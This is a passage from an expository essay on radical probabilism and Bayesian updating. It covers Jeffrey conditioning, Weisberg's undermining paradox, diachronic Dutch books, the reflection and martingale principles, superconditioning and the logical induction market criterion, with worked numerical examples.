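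To swap the glances themselves, we need to measure how strong each one was. Field proposed using the Bayes factor, which is the new odds divided by the old odds. The first glance took the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36, and the second took them from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. If we apply these factors in the opposite order, your credence goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.9, the same final value. Like the ratio in virtual evidence, the Bayes factor is multiplied by the old odds to get the new odds.

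Daniel Garber found a problem with this in 1980. Suppose that one look at the cloth raises your credence in green from 0.3 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. If you look again from the same place and the cloth looks the same, another factor of 3.5 takes you to 0.84, and a third look takes you to 0.95. But staring at a cloth in bad light shouldn't make anyone certain of its colour. The looks are not independent, so Pearl's condition for using virtual evidence fails. If each experience has a fixed factor, the calculation doesn't account for that dependence.

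In 2002, Carl Wagner proved that, under mild assumptions about the two partitions, two Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order only if each has the same Bayes factors whether it comes first or second. This makes Field's rule hard to avoid if order is not to matter. Weisberg notes in *Varieties of Bayesianism* that Wagner saw the result as a defence of Jeffrey's rule, since order doesn't affect the outcome of Jeffrey updates when the strength of each experience stays the same.

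The same consideration applies to learning from other people's opinions. If you average your probability with each person's in turn, the result depends on the order. Starting from 40%, you end at 40% if you average with someone at 80% and then with someone at 20%, but at 55% if you do it the other way round. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, show that requiring order not to matter strongly favours one particular way of merging two opinions, which is different from averaging them.

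### When later news undermines the evidence

Weisberg thinks Jeffrey's rule has a more serious problem, which Wagner's theorem helps to reveal. Suppose you see what looks like a red jellybean and then notice that the lamp has a red tint. You should now be less confident that the jellybean is red. Before you looked, you would rightly have considered the tint irrelevant to the jellybean's colour, and it matters now only because it gives you reason to doubt what you saw.

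But a rigid update can't make the light's tint relevant to the jellybean's color. Suppose you begin with credences of 0.1 that the jellybean is red and 0.01 that the light is tinted, and treat the two as independent. The glance then raises your credence that the jellybean is red to 0.9.

| | Red, tinted light | Red, normal light | Not red, tinted light | Not red, normal light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
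| Before the glance | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.891 |
| After the glance | 0.009 | 0.891 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

After the glance, your credence that the light is tinted is still 0.01, and your credence that the light is tinted and the jellybean is red is 0.009. If you now learn that the light is tinted, your credence in red is 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, so learning about the tint doesn't change it. This happens with any starting numbers. Independence means that your credence in a tint is the same whether or not the jellybean is red. Rigidity preserves both of those conditional credences, so the tint and the colour remain independent after the update.

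If you notice the lamp first, the sensible response to the glance is to stay at about 0.1. But then the order matters, because you ended at 0.9 when you looked before noticing the lamp. If the two orders must agree, Wagner's theorem implies that the glance has the same Bayes factor in both. That factor is 81, since the glance took you from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first order, so you would have to go up to 0.9 here too, even though you already knew that the light was making things look red.

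Weisberg presents this as a dilemma between commutativity, the requirement that order not matter in cases like this, and holism, the view that what an experience supports always depends on background beliefs. He attributes the problem to rigidity, which ordinary conditionalization also satisfies, so conditionalization has the same problem.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong partition. The rule requires rigidity, which clearly fails for "red" and "not red". The four possibilities in the table make a better partition. Suppose that in normal light a red jellybean is 81 times as likely to look red as one of another color, and that in tinted light every jellybean is as likely to look red as a red one is in normal light. You then multiply the first three credences by 81 and leave the fourth unchanged.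 After rescaling, your credence in red is 0.83. If you then notice the lamp, it returns to 0.1, the same value as if you had noticed the lamp first.

Weisberg had anticipated this move. He points out that with a fine enough partition, Jeffrey's rule can produce any new distribution, so it no longer rules anything out. There will also be other ways to undermine the evidence, such as news that you are a poor judge of colours. Wagner's reply seems right about the lamp, since nobody has to choose between the two requirements in that case. But it works only because you had already thought about the lighting. If the undermining news is of a kind you had never considered, you would have to revise your conditional credences without a rule, which radical probabilists allow.

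Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is any problem for Jeffrey's rule or for Bayesian epistemology in general. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on one's theories. This rule reduces to conditionalization when the meaning of the evidence doesn't depend on them.

### Conditioning on the experience

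The four-way update gives the same result as conditionalizing on the proposition that the jellybean looked red. A Bayesian may therefore say that Jeffrey's rule is unnecessary, because we can be certain of how things looked, and our conditional credences can account for poor light and poor eyesight.

Jeffrey answers that "it looked red" leaves out most of what the observer saw, and that she can't state the rest. Weisberg adds that she could even come to doubt that it looked red, for instance if a neurology lab told her that she often misjudges her own colour experiences. Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1980 that conditionalization can always reproduce a Jeffrey update if the observer learns her own new credence for certain, such as that she has become 60% confident of green. But this doesn't explain why she should have become 60% confident.

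In letters to Jeffrey in 1957, Rudolf Carnap asked where the new credences should come from, a question now known as the input problem. Carnap had considered a similar rule himself and given it up because he couldn't answer this question. Jeffrey never gave a general answer. Weisberg objects that Jeffrey's rule permits someone to become more confident in Marxism after smelling strawberries, which is surely a mistake.

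In *Imaginary Foundations* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz approaches the problem by designing a robot with an imperfect sensor. Many scenes produce the same signal. For example, a red cube in white light looks like a white cube in red light. It is better for the robot to store the probability of each signal given each scene, and to conditionalize on the signal, than to assign each signal a fixed set of new credences in the possible scenes. With fixed credences, the robot would lose what it already knew each time it received a signal. If two scenes produced a signal equally often, the robot would give them equal credence after receiving it, even if it had good evidence for one of them a moment before.

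This seems to require a mushroom-hunting robot to have beliefs about electrical events in its own wiring. Schwarz avoids this by adding tags to the robot's probability distribution, one for each signal. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the corresponding tag, but the tag doesn't have to describe anything. He calls the tags "imaginary" propositions, by analogy with imaginary numbers.

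Suppose the robot starts with credence 1/3 in each of red, green and blue. The probability of a certain tag is 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When the robot gets this tag, its credence in green rises to 1/2 and the other two fall to 1/4 each. Virtual evidence with a ratio of 2:1:1 would have produced the same credences. But the robot can also have a credence about which tag it will get next. If it expects a second look from the same place to produce the same tag whatever the colour, the second look will barely change its credences, so Garber's objection doesn't apply.

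This partly supports both sides of the original dispute. The robot becomes certain of something, as Lewis thought it must. But its credences about the world typically change by Jeffrey conditioning, and it may not be certain of anything about the cloth. Schwarz solves the input problem only by giving the robot more prior credences, and if those are silly, its conclusions will be too. He also admits that a realistic robot could not do the calculations exactly.

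Schwarz hasn't proved that this is the best way to update with imperfect sensors, either. *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence* compares his model with 2023 work by Yoaav Isaacs and Jeffrey Sanford Russell, who prove that some updates maximise expected accuracy, though on assumptions Schwarz finds implausible. In one of their cases, you always recognise your friend when she walks in, but you sometimes mistake a stranger for her. If a friend and a stranger are equally likely to walk in, and you mistake half of all strangers for your friend, your credence should be 2/3 when you seem to see her. You would be wrong to conditionalize on "this is my friend", even when it is true.

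### Learning how a proposition is true

Yablo argues that conditionalization can go wrong even when a person learns a proposition for certain, because she may also get some idea of what makes it true. In his main example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and an observer has bet that all three will land heads. She then learns that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. Her new credences should depend on how she learned this.

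| How she learns E | Credence that Al's and Betty's both landed heads | Credence that all three did |
|---|---|---|
| A sign announces that they were not both tails | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| She sees one of the two land heads, but can't tell whose it is | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| She twice glimpses a coin lying heads up, with an even chance that it was the same coin both times | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Conditionalizing on E gives the first row. In the second row, the coin she can't see still has an even chance of heads. In the third, there is a 1/2 chance that she has seen both coins and a 1/2 chance that one is still unseen, with an even chance of heads, so the total is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. Her credence in E is 1 in every row, but her credences conditional on E stay the same only in the first.

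Yablo proposes a rule he calls active conditioning. The observer lists the facts that her observation might have shown her, each of which would make E true. For each fact, she multiplies her new credence that she was shown it by her old credence in H given that she was shown it, and then adds the products. In the second row, she gives credence 1/2 to having seen Al's coin and 1/2 to having seen Betty's. Either way, the chance that both landed heads is 1/2, so that is her new credence. This is Jeffrey conditioning with a partition about what the observation showed instead of a partition about the coins. The update is rigid for that partition, but not for E.

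A Bayesian will object that the agent learned more than E. In the second row, she learned, for example, that the coin on the left landed heads, and conditionalizing on that also gives 1/2. Yablo concedes there is nothing definitively wrong with this approach, but thinks the extra propositions would usually be too complicated for anyone to have worked out their implications in advance. The objection seems right about the second row, where the extra proposition is simple, but it is less convincing for the third, where she would need a proposition about how similar the coins looked in the two glimpses and how much time passed between them.

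Yablo also claims that two statements can have different effects as evidence even if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Suppose a doctor tells you that your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken. This is logically equivalent to saying that it is sprained. If a sprain and a break are independent and you gave each a credence of 1/2, conditionalizing on either statement leaves your credence in a break at 1/2. But if you think it equally likely that the doctor found only a sprain and that she found both, active conditioning raises your credence in a break to 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

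A Bayesian can again say that you should conditionalize on the fact that the doctor chose those words, since doctors rarely mention a break for no reason. Yablo answers, much as Jeffrey did about the cloth, that you would have to be certain of exactly what you heard, including how she said it, and know beforehand how likely a break was given each way she might have put it.

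## Changing one's mind without a fixed rule

Jeffrey conditioning is still a rule, but radical probabilists also allow changes of belief that no fixed rule produces. The best-known argument against allowing them is a Dutch book that David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973.

### The Dutch book for conditionalization

Take the astronomer from the eclipse example. Before the eclipse, her credence in E, the deflection of starlight, is 0.5, and her credence in H, general relativity, is 0.4 given E. Suppose that if she learns E, she will adopt a credence of 0.2 in H instead of 0.4. A bookie who knows this sells her three tickets before the eclipse, at prices she considers fair:

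- a ticket that pays $100 if H and E are both true, for $20
- a ticket that pays $40 if E is false, for $20
- a ticket that pays $20 if E is true, for $10.

Together, the first two tickets are a bet on H that refunds her money if E is false. If E is true, she has in effect paid $40 for a $100 ticket on H. But her credence in H is now only 0.2, so she is willing to sell the bookie the same kind of ticket for $20.

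| | E false | E and H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the three tickets | −$50 | −$50 | −$50 |
| The tickets pay her | +$40 | +$120 | +$20 |
| She sells a ticket on H | no sale | +$20 | +$20 |
| She pays out on that ticket | nothing | −$100 | nothing |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

Without the third ticket, she would lose $20 if E were true and break even otherwise. The third ticket spreads the loss over both cases. If she were going to adopt a credence above 0.4, the bookie would reverse every trade. Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that an agent who conditionalizes is safe from every scheme of this kind. Weisberg's explanation is that any bet she would accept after learning E is equivalent to a conditional bet she already considered fair.

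The bookie has to make the first three trades before the eclipse, so he needs to know in advance whether her credence in H will end up above or below 0.4. If he sells her the tickets and her credence then rises to 0.6, he has to pay $60 for the ticket on H, and she ends up $30 ahead. Suppose she considers 0.2 and 0.6 equally likely if E is true. By her credences, she then has a three-quarters chance of losing $10 and a one-quarter chance of gaining $30, which is a fair gamble.

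*Radical Probabilism* identifies this as the flaw in the argument. A bookie can take money from anyone if he knows something they don't, so his profit doesn't show that the agent is irrational. Defenders of the argument can reply that the bookie knows only her update rule, which she could know too. That is a good reply if she has a rule. The argument therefore shows that an agent who knows how she will respond to learning E must plan to conditionalize. If her evidence may be uncertain, it shows only that her plan must be rigid. It shows nothing about an agent who has no plan.

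Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, states what the argument for rigidity assumes. Suppose a person's credence in H is 0.9 given E and 0.2 given not-E. Tomorrow she will get some evidence about E, and the day after she will learn whether E is true. If she is sure she will learn nothing else in that time, then a credence of 0.5 in E tomorrow requires a credence of 0.55 in H, as in Jeffrey conditioning. Without the assumption that she learns only about E, this argument fails, and so does the argument for conditionalizing on E when she becomes certain of it.

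### Fluid updates

Demski uses the term "fluid update" for a non-rigid change that the agent could not have planned. For example, you may have no idea what you would think if you saw a convincing proof that P = NP, an unproved claim in computer science that most experts think is false, because you would have to study the proof first. By contrast, you may already know that if little green men landed in your yard, you would think you were hallucinating.

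Demski borrows another example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone thinks the odds against a hypothesis are a quadrillion to one, and then sees evidence that is a billion times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By conditionalization, the odds against it are still a million to one. Yudkowsky would conclude instead that his original odds were wrong. More ordinary cases include lowering a credence because you have often been overconfident about similar things, and becoming suspicious of a theory after a run of surprises, even though you can't think of a better one.

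A fluid update may depart from the old conditional credences, but the agent shouldn't expect it to do so in a particular direction. The astronomer may end up at 0.2 or 0.6 after learning E, as long as the average she expects beforehand is 0.4. This condition also made the bookie's scheme a fair gamble. Demski doesn't prove the condition, and he warns that it may need further assumptions.

### The martingale property

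An agent without a plan can still be open to a Dutch book. Suppose her credence in A is 0.60, but she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.80 or 0.20 next week, so her expected future credence is 0.50. Today, a bookie sells her a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if A is true. He also pays her $0.50 for a promise to pay him next week an amount in dollars equal to her credence in A at that time. Next week, he uses that payment to buy the ticket back, so she loses $0.10 whatever her new credence is.

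| Bookie's trades | If her credence becomes 0.8 | If it becomes 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket on A | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |
| Buys the contract | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Collects on the contract | +$0.80 | +$0.20 |
| Buys the ticket back | −$0.80 | −$0.20 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

The bookie keeps 10 cents without knowing whether A is true or what her future credence will be. If she expected her credence to rise, he would reverse the trades. To avoid a guaranteed loss, her present credence must equal the credence she expects to have, which is the martingale property. This follows from the probability axioms for a conditionalizer, but for a radical probabilist it is one of the main limits on how beliefs may change. Michael Goldstein and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published versions of the result in 1983 and 1984.

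Skyrms gets the same result from a theorem about markets, without assuming any model of how beliefs change. Suppose that tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. If apples cost $1 today and oranges cost $3, you can sell an orange that you don't have yet for $3, buy two apples, and keep $1. Tomorrow, the two apples will be worth at least $2, which is more than enough to buy the orange you owe. To rule out profits like this, today's prices must be a combination of tomorrow's possible prices, each multiplied by some non-negative number. (The numbers need not add up to 1, since all prices could rise together.)

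Skyrms then treats a credence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if a proposition is true. He uses this to derive even the addition rule for probabilities. Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that tomorrow everyone will learn which of them is true, if either is. Tomorrow, a ticket on "A or B" will be worth as much as separate tickets on A and B together, so it must be worth as much as them today. This argument assumes that people will eventually learn the truth, so for someone who thinks that some propositions will never be settled, even in principle, coherence over time doesn't lead to the usual axioms.

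### Trusting one's future credences

Van Fraassen's own principle, which he called Reflection, is stronger than the martingale property. It concerns a person's present credence in A on the supposition that her future credence in A will be r:

P(A | future credence in A is r) = r.

Demski calls this strong self-trust. If she learned what she was going to believe, she would believe it already.

Skyrms derives the reflection principle with two tickets. One pays $1 if an agent's credence in A tomorrow is 0.9. The other pays $1 if her credence tomorrow is 0.9 and A is true. If her credence tomorrow is 0.9, the first ticket will be worth $1 to her and the second $0.90. Otherwise, both will be worthless. The second must therefore cost nine tenths as much as the first today, so her present credence in A, given that tomorrow's will be 0.9, is 0.9.

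An agent's credences can have the martingale property and still violate reflection. Suppose her credence in A is 0.6, and she is about to take a pill that will change it to 0.9 or 0.3, with an even chance of each and no connection to whether A is true. Her expected future credence is 0.6, as the martingale property requires. But her present credence in A, conditional on ending up at 0.9, is still 0.6.

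Van Fraassen's Dutch book exploits this gap. The bookie buys a ticket on A from her for $0.60, agreeing to cancel the sale unless her credence in A becomes 0.9. He also sells her, for $0.15, a ticket that pays $0.30 if her credence becomes 0.9. If it does, he sells her a ticket on A for $0.90. His $0.30 profit on the two tickets on A covers the $0.30 he owes her, so he keeps the $0.15. If her credence becomes 0.3, they cancel the first sale and the $0.30 ticket pays nothing, so he again keeps the $0.15.

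Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that the bookie has to learn her new credence without error. Suppose it is 0.9 but the bookie believes it is 0.3, so he doesn't make the last sale. If A is false, she ends up $0.75 ahead. Nobody has perfect access to other people's credences, or even to their own. Rescorla concludes that violating reflection doesn't guarantee a loss. He thinks the book against agents who follow a rule other than conditionalization doesn't need the assumption that the bookie makes no such errors, though he leaves open whether it succeeds as an argument.

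The same worry applies to the martingale book, since the contract pays out according to the agent's future credence. It does not affect Skyrms's version as long as credences are the posted prices of a market, which anyone can look up. The worry is more serious for a person, whose credences nobody posts.

### When future beliefs deserve no trust

Most philosophers reject reflection as a general rule because of cases like the pill in *Radical Probabilism*. David Christensen gave the example of someone who knows she will be drunk at midnight and expects to be confident then that she can drive home safely. Reflection requires her to be confident of it now. William Talbott pointed out that people also forget things. You may be certain of what you ate today and know that your credence in it will be about 0.1 in a year, but that is no reason to doubt it today.

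Christensen also questioned the form of the argument. The agent accepts some bets by her present credences and others by her later ones, so no single set of credences makes all of them fair. A bookie can make money in the same way from two friends with credences of 0.60 and 0.50, by selling a ticket to the first and buying it from the second, but this doesn't show that either friend is irrational. If the objection works, it counts against radical probabilists as much as against their opponents, because the constraints that radical probabilists accept also rest on bets made at different times.

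They reply that a person should trust her future credences only if they come from a process she endorses. Demski writes that a radical probabilist has an idea of good reasoning and trusts what it will lead to, but not whatever she happens to believe next. The pill interrupts her reasoning, so she has no reason to defer to the result. The philosopher Simon Huttegger similarly argues that reflection is required of any agent who considers herself to update rationally. He also gives an argument for it based on expected accuracy, which doesn't depend on betting.

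Briggs (2009) takes a similar position from a Bayesian starting point, arguing that some Dutch books reveal incoherence while others reveal something less blameworthy. Briggs also holds that an agent who is nearly certain she will conditionalize should nearly satisfy the reflection principle.

This reply answers the counterexamples, but it makes reflection a weaker requirement. Coherence alone doesn't determine which processes an agent should endorse. Two people may both reason well by radical probabilist standards and still not trust each other at all. Demski admits that we have no clear specification of our own thinking, so we can't always tell whether a change of mind continues it or disrupts it.

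### The value of free information

The difference between thinking and taking the pill also affects decisions. Suppose the agent with credence 0.60 in A can accept or decline a bet that wins her $1 if A is true and loses her $1 if it is false. If she decides now, she should accept, and her expected gain is $0.20.

Suppose she can first think about A at no cost, and expects this to leave her probability for A at 0.9 or 0.3, with an even chance of each. If she trusts the result, she expects to gain $0.80 in the first case, and in the second she will decline and gain nothing. Her overall expectation is $0.40, so thinking first is worth up to $0.20 to her.

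The pill leads to the same two credences and the same two choices. But she doesn't think A is any more likely if the pill takes her to 0.9, so accepting the bet is still worth only $0.20 in that case. Her overall expectation falls to $0.10, and she should pay up to $0.10 to avoid the pill.

Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* the classical theorem that free information never has negative expected value for an agent who conditionalizes. Deciding after she looks at the evidence has at least as high an expected utility as deciding before. In *The Structure of Radical Probabilism* (1997), he showed that coherence over time is enough for this result, even if the agent doesn't learn by conditionalizing. She could always ignore what she has learned and choose as she would have before. If she trusts her new credences and acts on them, she will change her choice only when the new one is better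 by those credences.

Huttegger and Nielsen (2020), in *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation*, also use the connection in the other direction, using the value of information to justify reflection and martingale principles. This helps explain what an endorsed process is. If someone would pay to avoid a change in her beliefs, even though the change would cost her nothing and she could act on the result, she doesn't regard it as learning.

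### Convergence and calibration

Demski holds that no single change of mind is irrational, but that changing one's mind back and forth forever is. Suppose an agent's credence in A keeps falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6. Each time the credence falls, a bookie can buy from the agent, for at most $0.40, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. When the credence rises, the bookie can sell the ticket back for at least $0.60, making at least $0.20 per swing.

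This bookie can lose up to $0.40, because her credence may stop rising after he has bought a ticket and A may be false. He would be certain of a profit only if he knew that she would keep changing her mind, which is the sort of knowledge about future beliefs that made the book for conditionalization unfair. Logical induction, the formal theory behind Demski's version, counts such bookies anyway.

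Skyrms gives a different argument, in which the bookie doesn't risk anything. Coherence over time makes an agent's successive credences a martingale, and a martingale with values between 0 and 1 provably converges with probability 1. The bookie's trades help explain why. They are all fair by the agent's own credences, so his expected profit is zero. He makes at least $0.20 on each completed swing and can lose at most $0.40 on an unfinished one, so the expected number of completed swings can't be more than two. She must therefore give probability zero to infinitely many swings.

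The standard form of this theorem assumes countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinitely many propositions that exclude one another. De Finetti rejected that assumption. According to Skyrms, Sandy Zabell proved a version of the convergence result in 2002 that doesn't need the assumption and allows only finitely many bets at each time.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions. Skyrms's argument shows that a coherent agent is certain her credences will settle, but not that they will. This is the situation of the learner with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin. Her credences are a martingale under her own probabilities, and she gives probability zero to the endless swings that actually occur. Only a bookie willing to risk money can show that something is wrong. Demski's claim that radical probabilism guarantees convergence without realizability therefore depends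 on allowing such bookies.

Calibration depends on them too. An agent is calibrated if the things she gives a credence of 80% happen 80% of the time. If they happen 90% of the time instead, a bookie who keeps buying $1 tickets from her for $0.80 will make an average of $0.10 on each, but he may lose on any particular ticket and could be unlucky for a long time. Demski notes that logical induction treats this as a valid Dutch book, and he isn't sure whether other versions of radical probabilism do.

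Conditionalization doesn't guarantee calibration either, although many Bayesians track their calibration. An agent who notices that she has been underconfident can raise her credences, which is a fluid update. Rescorla, following Sherrilyn Roush, describes a witness who is 95% confident that she saw John commit a crime, but has strong evidence that people this confident are usually overconfident, so that even her present credence deserves suspicion. A radical probabilist can lower her credence without first describing her eyesight and memory in her prior.

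### Is every update conditioning on hidden evidence?

A Bayesian may say that fluid updates seem to follow no rule only because we can't see all the evidence. Demski imagines a roommate who conditionalizes perfectly on everything she sees and hears. You can't keep track of it all, so her beliefs seem to you to shift without a formula, though she can sometimes give a reason. She might tell you that she no longer wants a cat because she saw a hairball in a neighbour's apartment. This model is called Bayes with a side channel. Perhaps we can't keep track of all the evidence that shifts our own beliefs either.

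Persi Diaconis and Zabell proved in 1982 that nearly any change of belief fits this description. Let P be the old credences and P′ the new ones. Some larger probability space contains a proposition that takes P to P′ by conditionalization if and only if there is a number B such that, for every possibility w,

P′(w) ≤ B × P(w).

This result is known as superconditioning. With finitely many possibilities, it holds as long as the agent never raises a credence from zero. Suppose the astronomer's credences in her three possibilities change after a month of calculations. Her largest proportional increase is from 0.2 to 0.6, so B can be 3. The probability of the hidden evidence in each possibility w is then P′(w) / (3 × P(w)).

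| | H and E | not-H and E | not-H and not-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old credence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the hidden evidence | 1 | 1/3 | 1/15 |
| Old credence × that probability | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| New credence, after rescaling | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Almost any single change passes this test, so Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, considers all the credences that an agent might move to. He proves that conditionalization can reproduce the whole set of possible changes if and only if the old credences are a weighted average of the possible new ones. For example, an agent at 0.6 passes if it may move to 0.9 or 0.3, with weights of one half each, but fails if it may move only to 0.8 or 0.7. The weights are the probabilities of the hidden evidence, and the agent needs no opinion about them. Huttegger thinks failing this test is a sign that a change isn't learning.

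He also thinks the theorem softens an old disagreement. Lewis held that ideally rational agents always conditionalize, and that Jeffrey's advice was for fallible people who might mistake their evidence. Huttegger's theorem implies that a fallible agent who passes the test has an ideal counterpart who makes the same changes by conditionalizing. Skyrms had similarly suggested that a machine whose beliefs shift without a visible rule could be conditionalizing in a machine language its engineer can't read.

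But passing the test doesn't show that there was any evidence. The pill also takes the agent from 0.60 to 0.9 or 0.3, so it passes if we look only at her credence in A. It fails only if we include her beliefs about which credence the pill will give her. The Bayesian is right that a sensible fluid update has the same form as conditionalization, but we can usually work out the hidden proposition only after the update, so the agent can't use it beforehand to decide what to believe.

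Demski adds that Bayes with a side channel doesn't guarantee convergence or calibration. The roommate could conditionalize on every detail of the world using only false hypotheses. So if we allow bookies who risk money, radical probabilism requires more of her than Bayesianism does.

### Where the updates come from

A more serious problem is that radical probabilism doesn't say how to update. In Demski's dialogue, the defender of standard updating argues that epistemology should give advice about forming beliefs, which requires a formula. The defender adds that any formula makes updates predictable and that predictable updates have to be rigid, so radical probabilism either gives no advice or leads back to conditionalization or Jeffrey's rule.

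Demski has Jeffrey reply, correctly, that advice doesn't have to be a formula. The theory advises agents, for example, to correct for past overconfidence and not to expect their credence to move in a particular direction. But this is mostly advice about what to avoid. An agent who meets every constraint may still learn very slowly, or settle on a poor answer to a question she gets no feedback on. Demski compares Jeffrey's account to describing a particle drifting in a fluid without describing the fluid.

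Standard Bayesians have a similar gap, because they take the prior and the observations as given, but their theory specifies exactly what an agent should do once she has them. Radical probabilism puts less weight on the prior, since an agent can revise her beliefs as if she had started from a different one, but then it needs a reason for her to make one revision instead of another. Huttegger's book partly fills this gap with an account, in Jeffrey's tradition, of how to learn consistently from more limited inputs than Bayesians usually assume.

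Demski's best answer to the dilemma is that an agent can follow a formula without being able to predict the result. When she is working out whether a large number is prime, a fixed procedure may determine her credence at every step, but she may be unable to predict that credence without carrying out the procedure. A bookie with a faster computer could find out first and take her money, but he would again be using knowledge she doesn't have. The answer still needs an actual procedure that also satisfies the constraints, and logical induction was designed to be one.

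## Logical induction as a working example of radical probabilism

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that proof or computation can settle without new observations. Suppose you know which program a computer is running, but not what it will print. If its input came from a coin toss you didn't see, you have to look at the coin. If the program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, your uncertainty is logical, and you can resolve it by calculating. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce a procedure that assigns credences to mathematical claims.

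The probability axioms don't allow uncertainty about the digits of π. They require that if A implies B, your credence in B is at least as high as your credence in A. Suppose a particular digit of π is even. In logic, any statement implies every truth of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is even, and you must be at least as sure of that as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who obeyed the axioms perfectly would therefore learn nothing by calculating.

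Demski finds logical uncertainty the best reason to be a radical probabilist. *Radical Probabilism* treats fluid updates mainly as the result of thinking for longer and reaching a better conclusion. A defender of conditionalization can always suppose that hidden evidence explains a change of mind about a cloth or a crime. When someone changes their mind about a digit of π, the only evidence that could explain it is the result of the calculation. But a coherent prior already gives each possible result a probability of 0 or 1, so conditionalizing on the actual result changes nothing.

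In 1967, Hacking proposed the weaker requirement that a person's credences respect an implication only once she has proved it. That still leaves open what she should believe before she has a proof. If she has no idea what some distant digit of π is, a credence of 10% that it is a 7 seems right and 90% seems wrong, although neither conflicts with anything she has proved.

### A market in sentences

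Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices. A share in a sentence of a formal language is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the reasoner posts a price for each sentence and has to buy or sell shares at that price. A slow "deductive process" also produces a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

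The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader outputs an order, which states how many shares of each sentence it will buy or sell as a function of the prices so far. An efficient trader outputs its order in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

To value a trader's shares before any proof has appeared, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every plausible world. This is any assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let Tᵢ be what the trader gains and gives up on day i, including cash, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be its net worth after day n in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

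{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, and W is any world plausible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is called a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50 in any plausible world. From day 10 on, the net worth is $0.50 times the number of days, so the trader exploits the market.

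This standard is more lenient than the usual Dutch book. An ordinary bookie can beat you by knowing a single logical fact that you don't, so only a logically omniscient person is safe from him. Under this standard, the bookie must be an efficient program, and a profit that stops growing doesn't count. The standard is stricter in one way, because it also counts bookies who risk a limited amount of money.

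A trader can exploit the market even by trading on sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30, spending $5. Once "A or B" is on the list of proven sentences, the trader's shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. Skyrms's market argument for the addition rule needed people to learn the truth eventually, but this argument doesn't.

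### A trader that profits from swings

The bookie who bought below $0.40 and sold above $0.60 isn't quite a legitimate trader, because an order has to be a continuous function of the prices. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below $0.50. Without the continuity requirement, a trader could buy at every price below $0.50 and sell at every other price, so it would trade no matter what the price was. A continuous order that buys at some prices and sells at others must make no trade at some price in between.

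A small change makes the bookie continuous. Suppose it always holds between zero and one share. At $0.40 it buys nothing, and at $0.38 or less it buys enough to hold a full share. Between those prices, it buys a fraction of that amount that rises steadily from zero to one as the price falls. Sales work the same way, from nothing at $0.60 to everything it holds at $0.62 or more.

| Day | Price | Order | Net worth if true | Net worth if false |
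|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $0.39 | buys half a share | +$0.305 | −$0.195 |
| 3 | $0.30 | buys half a share | +$0.655 | −$0.345 |
| 4 | $0.61 | sells half a share | +$0.46 | −$0.04 |
| 5 | $0.70 | sells half a share | +$0.31 | +$0.31 |

Like the original bookie, the trader risks at most $0.40 and makes at least $0.20 on every full swing, so it would exploit the market if the swings never stopped. A logical inductor's price for a sentence therefore can't swing forever between these levels, or any other two, and must converge.

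### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm works out what the traders would do at different prices and picks prices at which they can't make much money. It lists the efficient traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid order within its limit, it doesn't trade that day. The kth trader on the list joins on day k.

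The algorithm then gives each trader a budget to limit its losses. Suppose a trader has a budget of $1 and is down $0.60 in some plausible world. If its next order could lose another $0.80 in that world, the algorithm halves the order. The algorithm runs a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget and combines the copies into one "trading firm", multiplying the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink fast enough that the firm can never lose more than $2 in total.

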